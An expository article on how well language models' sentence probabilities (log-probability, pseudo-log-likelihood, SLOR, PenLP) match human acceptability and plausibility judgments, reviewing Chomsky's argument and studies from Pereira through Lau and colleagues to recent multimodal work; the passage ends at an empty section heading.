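# Whether language models' sentence probabilities match human judgments of plausibility and acceptability

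## Sentence probabilities and human judgments

A language model is a computer program that assigns probabilities to text. Given the beginning of a sentence, it computes how likely each word in its vocabulary is to come next, and researchers can combine these probabilities to get one for the whole sentence. People also judge sentences, and can tell immediately whether one sounds right (acceptability) and whether it describes an ordinary event or an absurd one (plausibility). Linguists have long disagreed about how closely sentence probabilities match these judgments. Since neural models became good at prediction, researchers have also tested the question by giving the same sentences to models and people and comparing the results.

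Linguists want to know whether a system that learns only by predicting words can acquire anything like a grammar. Some psychologists and neuroscientists treat language models as candidate accounts of how people process sentences, and such an account is wrong in at least one respect if the model's probabilities conflict with people's judgments.

### From a sentence to a number

The textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2025) introduces prediction with an unfinished sentence about the water of Walden Pond, which is "so beautifully ...". The next word is likely to be "blue", "green" or "clear", but not "refrigerator". An autoregressive model computes a probability for each possible next token from the tokens before it. A token is the unit the model reads, either a whole word or a piece of one. "Beehive" may be a single token for one model and "bee" plus "hive" for another.

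The chain rule of probability defines the probability of a sentence as the probability of its first word, times the probability of the second word given the first, times the probability of the third given the first two, and so on to the end. The figures below, invented for illustration, are what a model might produce for "The dog barked loudly".

| Word | Words before it | Probability (invented) | Natural logarithm |
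|---|---|---|---|
| The | none | 0.05 | −3.00 |
| dog | The | 0.01 | −4.61 |
| barked | The dog | 0.04 | −3.22 |
| loudly | The dog barked | 0.10 | −2.30 |

The four probabilities multiply to 0.000002, or two in a million. Longer sentences give numbers too small to handle comfortably, so researchers add the logarithms instead:

log P(sentence) = the sum, over all tokens, of log P(token | the tokens before it)

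Here the sum, which is the sentence's log-probability, is about −13.1. The closer the log-probability is to zero, the more probable the sentence. Surprisal is the log-probability with the sign reversed, 13.1. If the last word were "purple", with an invented probability of one in a million, the log-probability would drop to about −24.6, and the sentence would be 100,000 times less probable.

A single log-probability means little by itself. Each extra word adds a negative term, so a long sentence nearly always scores below a short one, however good it is. Rare words also lower the score. Researchers therefore correct for length and word frequency, or keep length constant. *Testing the limits of natural language models for predicting human language judgments* (Golan, Siegelman and colleagues, 2022) used only eight-word sentences.

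A masked model needs a different score, because it learns to fill in hidden tokens from the text on both sides and has no built-in order in which to apply the chain rule. The usual substitute is the pseudo-log-likelihood, or PLL, which Salazar, Liang and colleagues (2019), in *Masked Language Model Scoring*, tested on a large scale. One makes as many copies of the sentence as it has tokens, hides a different token in each copy, and adds up the log-probabilities that the model gives the hidden tokens:

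PLL(sentence) = the sum, over all tokens, of log P(token | all the other tokens)

For "The dog barked loudly", there are four copies, each with a different word masked. In one, the model must predict "dog" from "The", "barked" and "loudly". The sum of the four log probabilities is not the logarithm of a true probability, because "dog" helps predict "barked" and "barked" helps predict "dog", so the same evidence counts twice. This makes the score badly misleading for some strings.

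### The families of model

An n-gram model is a table of counts. The 2-gram version divides the number of times a pair of words occurs in a body of text by the number of times the first word occurs. The 3-gram version does the same with triples, so it looks back at most two words. A recurrent network is trained to predict the next word. It reads one word at a time and updates an internal state that carries information forward. The long short-term memory network (LSTM) is a more elaborate recurrent network.

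Almost all current language models are transformers, which use many tokens of context at once. GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, is an autoregressive transformer, trained only to predict each token from the ones before it. BERT, which Google released in 2018, is a masked transformer. Its developers hid 15 percent of the tokens in its training text and trained it to restore them, and also trained it to predict whether one sentence follows another. RoBERTa (2019) has the same architecture as BERT, but its developers dropped the second task and trained it for longer on more text. Most recent large models are autoregressive transformers like GPT-2. Companies usually train them further to follow instructions, and a model without that further training is called a base model.

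### What people judge

Experimenters have put at least three different questions to people, and linguists care about a fourth property that people cannot report directly. One awkward sentence pulls all of these apart:

*The mouse that the cat that the dog chased caught escaped.*

The sentence "The mouse that the cat that the dog chased caught got away" is grammatical. English allows "the cat that the dog chased", and applying the same rule again produces the whole sentence. Its acceptability, meaning how natural it sounds to a native speaker, is low because most readers get confused by the three verbs at the end. Its plausibility is high because a dog could easily chase a cat that had caught a mouse, and the mouse could get away. Yet people are unlikely to encounter the sentence outside a linguistics book.

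Linguists use judgments of how acceptable a sentence sounds as evidence for theories of which sentences are grammatical. In *Colorless green ideas do sleep furiously*, Sprouse, Yankama and colleagues (2018) observe that syntacticians mostly assume grammaticality and acceptability go together, but they also list known exceptions. Sentences with clauses nested inside one another can be grammatical and still sound bad. "The key to the cabinets are on the table" is ungrammatical, but many readers miss the error because of the nearby plural "cabinets".

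Ordinary sentences that are equally plausible can also differ in how likely people are to encounter them. *What Can String Probability Tell Us About Grammaticality?* (Hu, Wilcox and colleagues, 2025) compares "He went to the store" with "Cordelia went to the store". Both are acceptable and equally plausible, but people write "he" far more often than "Cordelia".

Golan and colleagues asked participants which sentence they would be more likely to encounter in the world, as speech or written text. The instructions gave two worked examples. "I should drink some water before we go" is more likely than "The puppies rode on top of the horses" because of what happens in the world, and "It is the only thing I think about" is more likely than "I want have fun with my friends today" because the latter contains a grammatical error. The question therefore deliberately mixes grammar with plausibility.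 Golan and colleagues treated the answers as a measure of acceptability, an assumption they acknowledge. Of all these judgments, likelihood of encounter is the closest to what a language model learns, since it is trained to predict text that people wrote. Acceptability and plausibility should affect its probabilities only as far as they affect what people write.

### Asking people, and scoring the match

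In a rating experiment, participants see one sentence at a time and mark how natural it sounds, often on a scale from 1 to 7. Some people never use the ends of the scale and others use them most of the time, so researchers commonly convert each person's ratings into distances from that person's own average before averaging across people. The sentences a participant has just seen also affect the next rating, and Golan and colleagues cite this as their reason for avoiding ratings.

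A forced choice avoids this by making the participant pick one of two sentences. It also works where ratings would bunch together. Sprouse and colleagues wanted judgments on 120 nonsense strings and doubted that a 7-point scale would spread them out. They paired every string with every other, collected four choices for each of the 7,140 pairs, and converted the wins and losses into scores with the Elo system from chess. The drawback of a forced choice is that it produces a winner even when the participant finds both sentences equally bad. Golan and colleagues reduced this problem by also asking participants how confident they were in each choice.

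For ratings, the natural measure of agreement is the correlation (r) between the model's scores and people's mean ratings. It ranges from −1 to 1, and its square is the share of the variation in ratings that the model's scores account for, so an r of 0.5 accounts for a quarter. Where linguists have only marked sentences as good or bad, Niu and Penn (2020), in *Grammaticality and Language Modelling*, recommend the point-biserial correlation, which relates a yes-or-no label to a continuous score without requiring a cut-off. All these correlations are computed across unrelated sentences, so they reflect every difference in topic and vocabulary as well as the difference under study.

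For pairs of sentences, researchers count how often the sentence with the higher probability is also the one people chose. Guessing would match people's choices 50 percent of the time. The comparison is cleanest with minimal pairs, two sentences that differ in one controlled respect, such as "The bankers thought the pilot embarrassed himself" and the same sentence with "themselves". However, this method counts a tiny difference in probability as much as a large one.

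People disagree with one another, so no model can match all of them. Researchers estimate the best agreement any model could reach, called the noise ceiling, from how well people predict one another. Golan and colleagues showed each set of sentence pairs to ten people. For a lower estimate of the ceiling, they predicted each person's choice from the majority choice of the other nine. For an upper estimate, they included the person's own choice in the majority.

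Suppose seven of ten people choose sentence A from a pair. Whichever person one leaves out, most of the other nine chose A, so the prediction is right for seven people and wrong for three. A model, which has to give one answer for everybody, can do no better than this 70 percent. If the ten split five to five, the remaining nine always favor the sentence that the left-out person rejected, by five to four. The lower estimate is then zero, although any answer would match half the participants. Evenly split pairs thus make the lower estimate too low, and a model that scores below it is missing something on which people agree. People often disagree about ordinary sentences too. When Golan and colleagues paired sentences from Reddit at random, at least nine of the ten people made the same choice in only 52.2 percent of trials.

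### Chomsky's sentence

In 1957 the linguist Noam Chomsky argued that probability was the wrong place to look for grammar. His evidence was two strings of the same five words:

*Colorless green ideas sleep furiously.*

*Furiously sleep ideas green colorless.*

Both strings are nonsense, so meaning cannot explain the difference between them. Any speaker of English recognises the first as a sentence, reads it aloud with normal intonation and remembers it fairly easily, but reads the second with a falling tone on every word, as if it were a list. Chomsky thought it fair to assume that neither string, nor any part of either, had ever occurred in English. A statistical model would then have to reject both as equally remote from the language. He also pointed out that a speaker may never have met "whale" or "of" after "I saw a fragile", but still knows which of them can follow.

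The argument contains a conceptual claim, that being grammatical and being probable are different properties, and a prediction, that no statistical model could tell the two strings apart. The prediction failed. Pereira (2000), in *Formal grammar and information theory*, traced the prediction to an unstated assumption that a model must give zero probability to anything it has not seen. That is true of a model that uses only observed frequencies. It gives an unseen word pair a probability of zero, and because the chain rule multiplies probabilities, any string containing that pair also gets zero. But statisticians already had methods, now known as smoothing, for reserving some probability for unseen events. One of the earliest, due to Alan Turing and I. J. Good, appeared in 1953.

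Pereira then tried the two strings on a small model of his own. It predicts each word from the one before, but by way of 16 hidden classes that the training procedure discovers for itself:

P(next word | word) = the sum, over the 16 classes, of P(class | word) × P(next word | class)

This leaves far fewer quantities to estimate. For a vocabulary of 10,000 words, a full table of word pairs has 100 million entries, while the version with classes has about 320,000. A pair like "green ideas" can receive a sensible probability even if it is missing from the training text, because words that behave like "green" often come before words that behave like "ideas". After training on newspaper text, the model gave Chomsky's sentence a probability about 200,000 times that of its reversal, a gap of roughly 12 in log-probability. Sprouse and colleagues, who defend categorical grammars, also concede that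 the original is more probable, by a factor of about 38 in their own calculation with three-word sequences.

Whether this refutes Chomsky depends on what he was attacking. *Generative Linguistics, Large Language Models, and the Social Nature of Scientific Success* (2025) agrees that the claim of equal remoteness is false for most language models, but argues that Chomsky's real target was any theory of learning that does not explain how a learner generalises beyond the sentences it has met. On that reading, Pereira's 16 classes supply the missing explanation. It is still disputed whether that explanation has to be specific to language. Chomsky held that it did, but Pereira saw no need, since general results in learning theory already explain how restrictions on a model let it generalise from limited data.

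One pair of strings is also weak evidence, and models have done worse in wider tests. Sprouse and colleagues had people judge all 120 possible orders of Chomsky's five words. Participants ranked three of them above the original, including "green colorless ideas sleep furiously". The scores of a 3-gram model, corrected for length and word frequency, correlated with the human ranking at only 0.32, and those of a recurrent network at 0.44. The 3-gram model's correlation is low because the model falls back on word pairs when a triple is missing from its training data. If the pair is missing too, it falls back on the frequencies of single words, which are identical for all 120 orders.

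Niu and Penn retrained Pereira's model and tested it on 10,657 example sentences from linguistics publications, each marked as acceptable or not. The correlation between its log-probabilities and the marks was always below 0.08. GPT-2 did better, at 0.15 to 0.27 depending on its size and the correction for length. On pairs of sentence types built to differ in one grammatical respect, its median correlation rose to between 0.47 and 0.57. Its uncorrected log-probabilities did best, with a correlation of about 0.76, at distinguishing 27 grammatical nonsense sentences from 36 sensible ones with the same sequence of word classes. The sample is small, but the result suggests that the model's probabilities followed sense more closely than grammar.

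GPT-2 dates from 2019, but the gap remains in newer work. In 2025, Hu and colleagues tested 280,000 sentence pairs in English and Chinese and found that probability separates grammatical from ungrammatical strings poorly when the strings are not compared within their pairs. Chomsky's conceptual claim has therefore held up better than his prediction. A language model gives every string a probability above zero, even an ungrammatical one, and a low probability may result from a grammatical error, an odd event or just an uncommon name.

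## Acceptability ratings of machine-translated sentences

Predicting acceptability from probability requires removing the effects of sentence length and word frequency, then comparing the adjusted scores with people's ratings of sentences that range from perfect to terrible. *Unsupervised Prediction of Acceptability Judgements* (Lau, Clark and Lappin, 2015) reported a first attempt. A longer article, *Grammaticality, Acceptability, and Probability* (Lau, Clark and Lappin, 2016; printed in *Cognitive Science* in 2017), also argues that people's knowledge of grammar may be probabilistic rather than a set of rules that a sentence either obeys or breaks.

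### Making bad sentences by translation

Published text contains many good sentences and few bad ones, and essays by language learners contain only certain kinds of errors. Clark, Lappin and a colleague had earlier made bad sentences by swapping and replacing words, but came to think that nobody can choose errors that way without bias. They therefore used machine translation to introduce errors. They took 600 sentences of 8 to 25 words from the British National Corpus, a large collection of British English, and used Google Translate to translate them into each of four languages (Norwegian, Spanish, Chinese and Japanese) and back into English. They kept 500 sentences translated through each language and 500 originals, 2,500 in all.

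One of the originals is about Indians who hunted animals and rival Indians. Its last few words show how the damage grew with the route:

| Translated through | End of the sentence | Mean rating (1 to 4) |
|---|---|---|
| nothing (original) | their firepower was deadly | 3.69 |
| Spanish | their firepower was mortal | 3.00 |
| Norwegian | their firepower fatal | 2.40 |
| Chinese | their firepower is fatal | 1.79 |
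| Japanese | firepower they were fatal | 1.18 |

The Chinese version scored lower than one would expect from its ending because it begins "When the Indians to hunt". The flaws involve both word choice and grammar. "Mortal" is an odd word in a grammatical clause, and "their firepower fatal" lacks a verb.

Lau and colleagues recruited raters on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. They asked how natural each sentence was, because they wanted a speaker's reaction and feared that the word "grammatical" would prompt people to recall school rules. Some raters chose between two options, some chose among four, and some moved a slider with 100 positions. Every batch of five sentences included an original that had not been machine-translated, and the researchers excluded raters who did not reliably rate the originals highly or who rated nearly everything highly. Average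 ratings from the three formats were highly correlated (0.92 to 0.94), so the researchers used the four-option ratings, about ten per sentence, for the comparison with models.

The average ratings covered the whole scale, but the same pattern would appear if each person sorted sentences into good and bad and people disagreed about the cutoff. Lau and colleagues therefore compared individual slider ratings of the sentences with ratings of how even or odd 21 numbers were and how fat or thin the figures in 50 drawings were. Hardly anyone used the middle of the slider for numbers, but people often did for bodies, and the sentence ratings resembled the body ratings. Individuals therefore do judge some sentences to be partly acceptable. As Lau and colleagues acknowledge, this doesn't settle whether grammaticality also comes in degrees. Grammaticality could be yes-or-no and judgments still be graded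 if memory limits and odd meanings also affect them.

### From log-probability to a score

No cut-off on raw probability can pick out the acceptable sentences. If the cut-off were 1 percent, at most 100 sentences could pass, because the probabilities of all possible sentences add up to 1. A lower cut-off would let more sentences pass, but still only a finite number, and English has infinitely many acceptable sentences.

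Raw log-probability is also a poor measure of acceptability because it depends heavily on sentence length. In the 2015 tests, a recurrent network's log-probabilities had a correlation of −0.86 with sentence length, while the correlation between people's ratings and length was only 0.13 in absolute value. Word frequency was a smaller problem. The network's scores had a correlation of 0.28 with the frequency of the rarest word in the sentence, compared with 0.07 for the ratings.

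Lau and his various colleagues tried several corrections. Three matter most:

mean log-probability = log P(s) / |s|

PenLP = log P(s) / ((5 + |s|) / (5 + 1))^0.8

SLOR = (log P(s) − log Pu(s)) / |s|

Here |s| is the number of tokens in the sentence s. Pu(s) is the product of the frequencies of its words, where a word's frequency is its share of all the words in a large body of text.

Mean log-probability is the average log-probability per token. PenLP also corrects for length, but its divisor grows more slowly than the sentence does, from 1.38 for four tokens to 1.97 for nine, so it only partly removes the penalty on long sentences. PenLP comes from machine translation, where systems use it to compare candidate translations of different lengths, and Lau and his co-authors adopted it only in 2020. Pauls and Klein devised SLOR, the syntactic log-odds ratio, in 2012 for another task. It compares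 the model's probability for a sentence with the probability the sentence would have if each word were drawn at random according to its frequency.

Lau and colleagues illustrate the frequency problem with "I saw a cat" and "I saw a yak", which are about equally acceptable. The table adds a longer sentence and a scrambled one. All the underlying probabilities are invented.

| Sentence | Log P | Log Pu | Mean log-probability | PenLP | SLOR |
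|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| I saw a cat | −14.5 | −24.6 | −3.63 | −10.5 | 2.53 |
| I saw a yak | −19.1 | −29.2 | −4.78 | −13.8 | 2.53 |
| I saw a cat in the garden this morning | −29.9 | −55.3 | −3.33 | −15.2 | 2.81 |
| I saw cat a | −23.7 | −24.6 | −5.93 | −17.1 | 0.23 |

For "I saw a cat", the mean log-probability is −14.5 / 4 = −3.63, PenLP is −14.5 / 1.38 = −10.5, and SLOR is (−14.5 + 24.6) / 4 = 2.53. This SLOR means that each word is on average about 12.6 times (e^2.53) as probable in its place as its overall frequency would make it.

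The nine-word sentence has the lowest raw log-probability, below the scrambled one. The mean and PenLP fix this by adjusting for length, but both still score the yak sentence below the cat sentence. SLOR scores those two sentences equally. I made "yak" 100 times rarer than "cat" both in general and after "I saw a", so the two differences cancel. The scrambled sentence has a SLOR close to zero because its word order makes the words hardly more predictable than a random draw would.

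On the 2,500 sentences, the recurrent network's raw log-probabilities correlated with the mean ratings at 0.32. Dividing them by sentence length raised the correlation to 0.39, and SLOR, which also corrects for word frequency, raised it to 0.53. Subtracting the word frequencies without dividing by length did not help (0.31), because each extra word then tends to add a positive amount, so long sentences score too high. These formulas are fixed in advance, but later researchers have fitted the size of each correction to people's ratings.

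### Which models came closest in the first study

All the models learned from about 100 million words of ordinary text, with no grammatical labels or acceptability ratings. The simplest were 2-gram, 3-gram and 4-gram models. Others used hidden word classes, like the model Pereira tried on Chomsky's sentence. One of these had a second layer that could represent phrase types, and another tracked the topic. The last model was a recurrent network.

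On the British sentences, SLOR scores from the 2-gram model correlated with the ratings at 0.34, and those from the 3-gram and 4-gram models at 0.41. Adding word classes raised the correlation to 0.45, adding the second layer raised it to 0.50, and the recurrent network reached 0.53. Tracking the topic lowered the correlation to 0.33, perhaps because a single sentence gives too little evidence of its topic. The recurrent network's scores account for 28 percent of the variation in the ratings.

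Lau and colleagues compared this with an estimate of how well one person does. For each sentence, they picked one rating at random, then correlated these ratings with the average of everyone else's. Repeating the procedure 50 times gave a correlation of 0.67. They then built new sets of translated sentences from Wikipedia in four languages and also tested textbook examples. The table gives correlations with the mean ratings, using SLOR for both models.

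| Test sentences | 4-gram model | Recurrent network | One person |
|---|---|---|---|
| British National Corpus | 0.41 | 0.53 | 0.67 |
| English Wikipedia | 0.41 | 0.57 | 0.74 |
| German Wikipedia | 0.55 | 0.69 | 0.77 |
| Spanish Wikipedia | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.70 |
| Russian Wikipedia | 0.57 | 0.61 | 0.66 |
| Textbook examples | 0.37 | 0.23 | 0.73 |

On machine-translated sentences, the recurrent network predicted acceptability ratings best in every language, and in Russian it did almost as well as a single human rater. The models were also tested on examples from David Adger's textbook *Core Syntax*. Five readers with linguistic training first marked the examples with odd meanings, so that the rest would be either acceptable or wrong only in their syntax. The readers agreed poorly about what counted as odd, and removing the doubtful cases left 133 sentences, on which the recurrent network did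 worse than the n-gram models.

Lau and colleagues explain this by noting that the examples are short and the error is usually at one word, which a model that uses only a few words of context can detect. In support, the best result on this set (0.51) came from a 2-gram model that scored each sentence only by its most surprising word. They also question whether such constructed sentences are representative enough to be the main evidence for theories of grammar. A less favorable explanation is that much of the recurrent network's success on translated sentences may come from detecting odd wording, since translation damages meaning and word choice as well as syntax. Lau and colleagues write that removing the sentences with odd meanings did not change the general level of their models' performance. This is roughly true for the n-gram models, but SLOR from the recurrent network dropped from 0.53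 to 0.23.

### Ratings after a context

*The Influence of Context on Sentence Acceptability Judgements* (Bernardy, Lappin and Lau, 2018) found that showing people the surrounding text raised their ratings of bad sentences and lowered their ratings of good ones. To find out why, *How Furiously Can Colourless Green Ideas Sleep?* (Lau, Armendariz and colleagues, 2020) compared a relevant context with an irrelevant one.

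The researchers took 50 sentences from the English Wikipedia, each with the three sentences before it. They used Moses, an older open-source translation system, to translate each sentence into Czech, Spanish, German and French and back into English. With the originals, this gave 250 test sentences. One group of Mechanical Turk workers rated the sentences alone, from 1 (bad) to 4 (good). A second group first read the three preceding sentences, and a third group first read three sentences from a different article. The researchers made sure that people read the context by having them pick its topic from four sets of keywords before they saw the test sentence. About 16 ratings per sentence remained after quality checks.

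Context changed the ratings only slightly. Average ratings for sentences shown alone correlated at 0.94 with those for the same sentences in a relevant context, and at 0.91 with those in an irrelevant context. Context also produced what Lau and colleagues call compression, in which sentences rated 1.5 or lower on their own gained an average of 0.45 points and those rated 3.5 or higher lost 0.08.

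Compression toward the middle of the scale was about as strong after an irrelevant context as after the real one. It should have vanished after the irrelevant context if it came from people using what they had just read to make sense of a bad sentence, so the paper attributes it to mental effort instead. A sentence averages close to 1 or 4 only if nearly everyone gives it the extreme rating, so any lapse of attention pulls the average toward the middle. Sentences also scored higher after their real context than after a random one, by a similar amount across the whole scale, which the paper attributes to coherence.

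*LLM and Human Modes of Representation* (Lappin, 2026) reports that Lau found the compression again in a reanalysis using a regression method designed to account for regression to the mean. Without such a method, some compression could appear because extreme scores in noisy averages tend to be partly luck and move toward the middle on a second measurement.

### Models that read in both directions

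The 2020 study by Lau and colleagues also tested transformers. It compared an LSTM and TDLM, an LSTM with a topic component, with the transformers GPT-2, BERT and XLNet. XLNet, released in 2019, is trained to predict the words of a text in many different orders, so it can score a sentence from left to right, like GPT-2, or score each word given all the others, like BERT. For BERT, the researchers used pseudo-log-likelihood. To give a model context, they put the three sentences before the test sentence and added up only the test sentence's log-probabilities.

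The table gives correlations with the mean ratings. For each correlation, the model and the raters received the same input, either the sentence alone or the sentence after a relevant or an irrelevant context.

| Model | Score | Alone | Relevant context | Irrelevant context |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | SLOR | 0.53 | 0.62 | 0.47 |
| TDLM | SLOR | 0.61 | 0.58 | 0.55 |
| GPT-2 | SLOR | 0.38 | 0.60 | 0.41 |
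| GPT-2 | PenLP | 0.56 | 0.59 | 0.51 |
| XLNet, left to right | SLOR | 0.52 | 0.61 | 0.46 |
| XLNet, both directions | PenLP | 0.66 | 0.74 | 0.64 |
| BERT, trained with capitals | PenLP | 0.63 | 0.66 | 0.61 |
| BERT, trained without capitals | PenLP | 0.70 | 0.73 | 0.66 |
| One person | – | 0.75 | 0.73 | 0.75 |

Models that used the words on both sides of each word did best, by a wide margin according to the authors. They suggest that left-to-right prediction may be the wrong assumption for acceptability. The strongest evidence is XLNet, because the same trained network was scored both ways. Its correlation without context rose from 0.52 with left-to-right scoring to 0.66 with scoring that used the words on both sides.

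BERT's lead over GPT-2 is less certain. Moses had removed the capital letters from the test sentences, and GPT-2 had learned from text that had them. Training BERT without capitals alone raised its correlation with human ratings by 0.05 to 0.07, so the BERT trained with capitals is the fairer comparison. GPT-2's correlation on the same sentences is 0.38 with SLOR and 0.56 with PenLP. With a relevant context and another correction, which divides the log-probability by the summed log-frequencies, it reaches 0.63, against 0.66 for the BERT trained with capitals. With only 250 sentences, a correlation of 0.63 has a 95 percent interval of roughly 0.55 to 0.70, and the real uncertainty is probably larger because the sentences are variants of only 50 originals. Golan and colleagues later found GPT-2 ahead of BERT on sentence pairs chosen to make models disagree.

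The rating procedure may also have favored models that use context from both directions, because raters saw the whole sentence at once and could reread it. Lau and colleagues note this and propose showing one word at a time or playing a recording, though a recording would add intonation to what people judge.

Without context, TDLM beat GPT-2 and left-to-right XLNet, although it had about a quarter as many parameters and was trained on 0.2 gigabytes of text, compared with GPT-2's 40. The researchers tentatively concluded that architecture matters more than scale. But they say they have not yet ruled out that TDLM did better because it was trained on lower-case Wikipedia text and the test sentences were also lower-case Wikipedia text.

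Relevant context generally raised the models' correlations with human ratings, even when the raters had seen no context. The LSTM's correlation with those ratings rose from 0.53 to 0.63. I suspect the preceding sentences make names and subject matter less surprising to the models, and people don't lower their ratings for unfamiliar names or subjects. Irrelevant context slightly lowered most of the correlations. XLNet was an exception because it needs preceding text to work properly, and GPT-2 improved or worsened depending on the score used.

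Later work has found a stronger effect of context on models. *Language model acceptability judgements are not always robust to context* (2022) placed sentences before minimal pairs and counted how often a model preferred the acceptable sentence in each pair. Longer stretches of acceptable sentences similar to the pair significantly improved the models' accuracy, and longer stretches of unacceptable ones lowered it to far below chance.

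Whether BERT matches human performance depends on how human performance is estimated. Lau and colleagues picked one rater at random for each sentence, correlated these ratings with the mean of the others, and averaged over 1,000 repetitions. This gave a human correlation of 0.75 for sentences without context, just above BERT's 0.70. They had first removed ratings far from each sentence's average, which makes raters look more alike. With those ratings included, the human figure was 0.66, and BERT scored higher.

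Either way the bar is low, because one rating on a four-point scale is a crude measurement that includes the rater's slips. The researchers also split the raters into two random halves and correlated the two averages, which gave 0.92, or 0.88 with the deleted ratings restored. This split-half correlation is a better guide to how much of the variation in the ratings a model could predict. BERT's correlation of 0.70 accounts for about half of that variation, while the averages from one half of the raters account for about 85 percent of the variation in the other half's averages.

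### Do spelling and word frequency explain the match?

A correlation of 0.5 is less impressive if a predictor much simpler than a language model does nearly as well. Wang, Kelly and Reitter (2019), in *Do We Need Neural Models to Explain Human Judgments of Acceptability?*, looked for such a predictor. They used 744 sentences that Heilman and colleagues had collected from essays by people learning English, with five ratings per sentence.

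They first tried to predict the ratings from semantic coherence, measured as how similar each word was to the rest of the sentence. To compare words, they represented each one by a list of numbers learned from the words that appear near it in text, so that words with similar uses have similar lists. Coherence alone hardly predicted the ratings, with an average correlation of 0.06 across their tests. When they added the number of misspelled words and the frequency of the words, the best version reached 0.46, which equals the typical agreement between one crowd worker and the average rating.

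The formula shows that the improvement came largely from counting misspellings. It raises the coherence score, a number between 0 and 1, to the power of the number of misspellings plus a constant. The best value of the constant was zero, so every sentence without a misspelling got a value of 1, whatever its coherence, and only word frequency could separate those sentences. Wang and colleagues conclude that this version relies heavily on misspellings. A variant that accounted for word order did better, at 0.49.

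They also found that on learners' essays, a recurrent network with a count of misspellings did no better (0.527) than a 4-gram model with the same count (0.528). Both beat the best result Lau and colleagues got from a single model on these essays in 2015, which was 0.47 with a 4-gram model.

Spelling mistakes matter less for translated sentences, because translation software makes few of them. Lau and colleagues had already found that adding a spelling count did not improve their results on these sentences, and their recurrent network beat the 4-gram model by 0.53 to 0.41. Wang and colleagues suspect that machine-made errors are easier for language models than the more varied errors of learners. Their critique does not overturn the translation result, but it limits how far the result generalizes. It also weakens any claim of human-level performance based on matching one rater, since a formula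 driven largely by spelling mistakes can do the same.

White and Rawlins (2020), in *Frequency, acceptability, and selection*, questioned whether acceptability follows from frequency. They studied verbs that take a whole clause, such as "think" and "wonder". English speakers accept "John thought that Bill saw someone" but not "John wondered that Bill saw someone", and a learner could in principle learn this by noticing that "wonder" seldom comes before "that". They collected ratings for 1,000 verbs in 50 sentence patterns, which they filled with words that carry little meaning, such as "someone", "something" and "happen", to keep the plausibility of the event from affecting the ratings. They then counted how often each verb occurs in each pattern in a very large body of text.

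The counts explained less than a third of the information in the ratings. Common statistical methods for finding simple regularities in the counts did only slightly better, but models with several layers of abstraction predicted the ratings quite well. White and Rawlins present this as evidence against the view, which they attribute to Lau, Clark and Lappin, that acceptability is just probability corrected for length and word frequency.

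The objection is strong against raw counts but much weaker against a neural model's probabilities. A recurrent network generalizes from words that behave alike, rather than looking up how often "wonder that" has occurred. White and Rawlins say a learner needs this sort of abstraction. Pereira's model did the same on a small scale with hidden classes.

### The linguists' objection and the reply

Sprouse and colleagues challenged the conclusion about grammar. They say most syntacticians treat the degrees in people's ratings as a nuisance caused by memory, meaning and the rating task, which a theory of grammar need not explain. Translation errors may also miss the contrasts that syntacticians care about. So they tested the 3-gram model and the recurrent network, both scored with SLOR, on sentences constructed by linguists: 150 pairs from the journal *Linguistic Inquiry*, the examples in Adger's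 textbook, and the 120 orders of the five words in Chomsky's "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously".

Sprouse and colleagues measured how well the models' scores correlated with ratings, how well they separated sentences that linguists had marked as good from those marked as bad, and whether they differed in the right direction when two sentences differed in one grammatical property. They estimated that the models explained 13 to 31 percent of the gradience in ratings, which categorical grammars leave unexplained, but lost 43 to 49 percent on the good-or-bad measure and 12 to 35 percent on the sentence-pair comparisons. They argue that anyone who wants to replace existing syntactic theories with such models must accept these losses or improve the models.

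In *Gradient Probabilistic Models vs Categorical Grammars*, Lappin and Lau replied that Sprouse and colleagues had not compared the recurrent network with an actual categorical grammar. The network's scores correlated with the linguists' labels at 0.40 for the journal pairs and 0.51 for the textbook. Sprouse and colleagues set these figures beside 0.71 and 0.87, which they credited to a categorical grammar but which are correlations between the linguists' own labels and the crowd's ratings. Lappin and Lau argue that treating the labels as a categorical grammar's output assumes that such a grammar exists, which is the point in dispute. Nobody has built one that can rate arbitrary sentences. If we instead treat 0.71 and 0.87 as the best any model could do, the network reaches 0.56 and 0.58 of that maximum. They add that the network had learned from ordinary British text and had never seen sentences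 like the linguists' examples.

They also doubt the labels. In one study by other researchers, the majority judgment of five linguistics PhD students differed from the published label for 13 percent of 200 example sentences.

The charge of circularity is valid but limited, and Sprouse and colleagues have not shown that a rule-based grammar would beat a language model. Still, in their data, linguists and untrained raters agree about something the network misses. On the controlled comparisons, where length, vocabulary and meaning mostly cancel out, the network was right 76 percent of the time for the journal pairs and 88 percent for both the textbook and Chomsky's words. That network was a small recurrent model from the mid-2010s. In 2020, PenLP scores on 100 of Adger's examples correlated with the ratings at 0.45 for GPT-2, 0.53 for BERT and 0.58 for bidirectional XLNet.

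### Pictures instead of text

Jang and colleagues (2026), whose experiment Lappin describes, repeated the context study with images. They collected sentences that had appeared online after the models' training ended, so the models could not have seen them, and degraded some of them by machine translation. GPT-5 generated a relevant image for each sentence, and the irrelevant image was one generated for a different sentence. People rated the sentences with a relevant image, an irrelevant image or no image. The models were recent systems that take both text and images, including GPT-4o and versions of Qwen2.5 and InternVL3.

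When models were asked to rate sentences without pictures, GPT-4o's ratings had a correlation of 0.89 with human ratings, InternVL3's 0.88 and Qwen2.5's 0.84. LLaVA-1.5's had a correlation of only 0.39, which Lappin attributes to a lack of training in following prompts. Its length-corrected log-probabilities still matched the human ratings well. For all the open models, correlations based on log-probability ranged from 0.72 to 0.79. These are rank correlations on new sentences, so they are not directly comparable with the 0.70 that BERT got in 2020. They do suggest that a model no longer has to read in both directions to reach that level, because Qwen2.5 and InternVL3 predict text from left to right, as GPT-2 does.

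Unexpectedly, people's ratings showed almost no compression when the context was a picture, whether relevant or not, while Qwen2.5's ratings with pictures were compressed much as people's had been after a text. Jang and colleagues suggest that people can set a picture aside when they rate a sentence, but cannot easily ignore a passage they have just read, because the passage and the sentence are both text. A model does not separate the two in this way, since it is trained to process an image as part of the context for whatever text comes next.

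## Scoring sentences with BERT and RoBERTa

BERT predicted people's ratings of translated sentences better than GPT-2 did, but Lau and colleagues had to score the two models differently. They scored GPT-2 with the logarithm of a probability and BERT with a pseudo-log-likelihood (PLL), which is not the logarithm of any probability BERT computes. Researchers have proposed several other scores for masked models, and for some sentence pairs the choice of score changes which sentence scores higher.

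### Why the order of prediction matters

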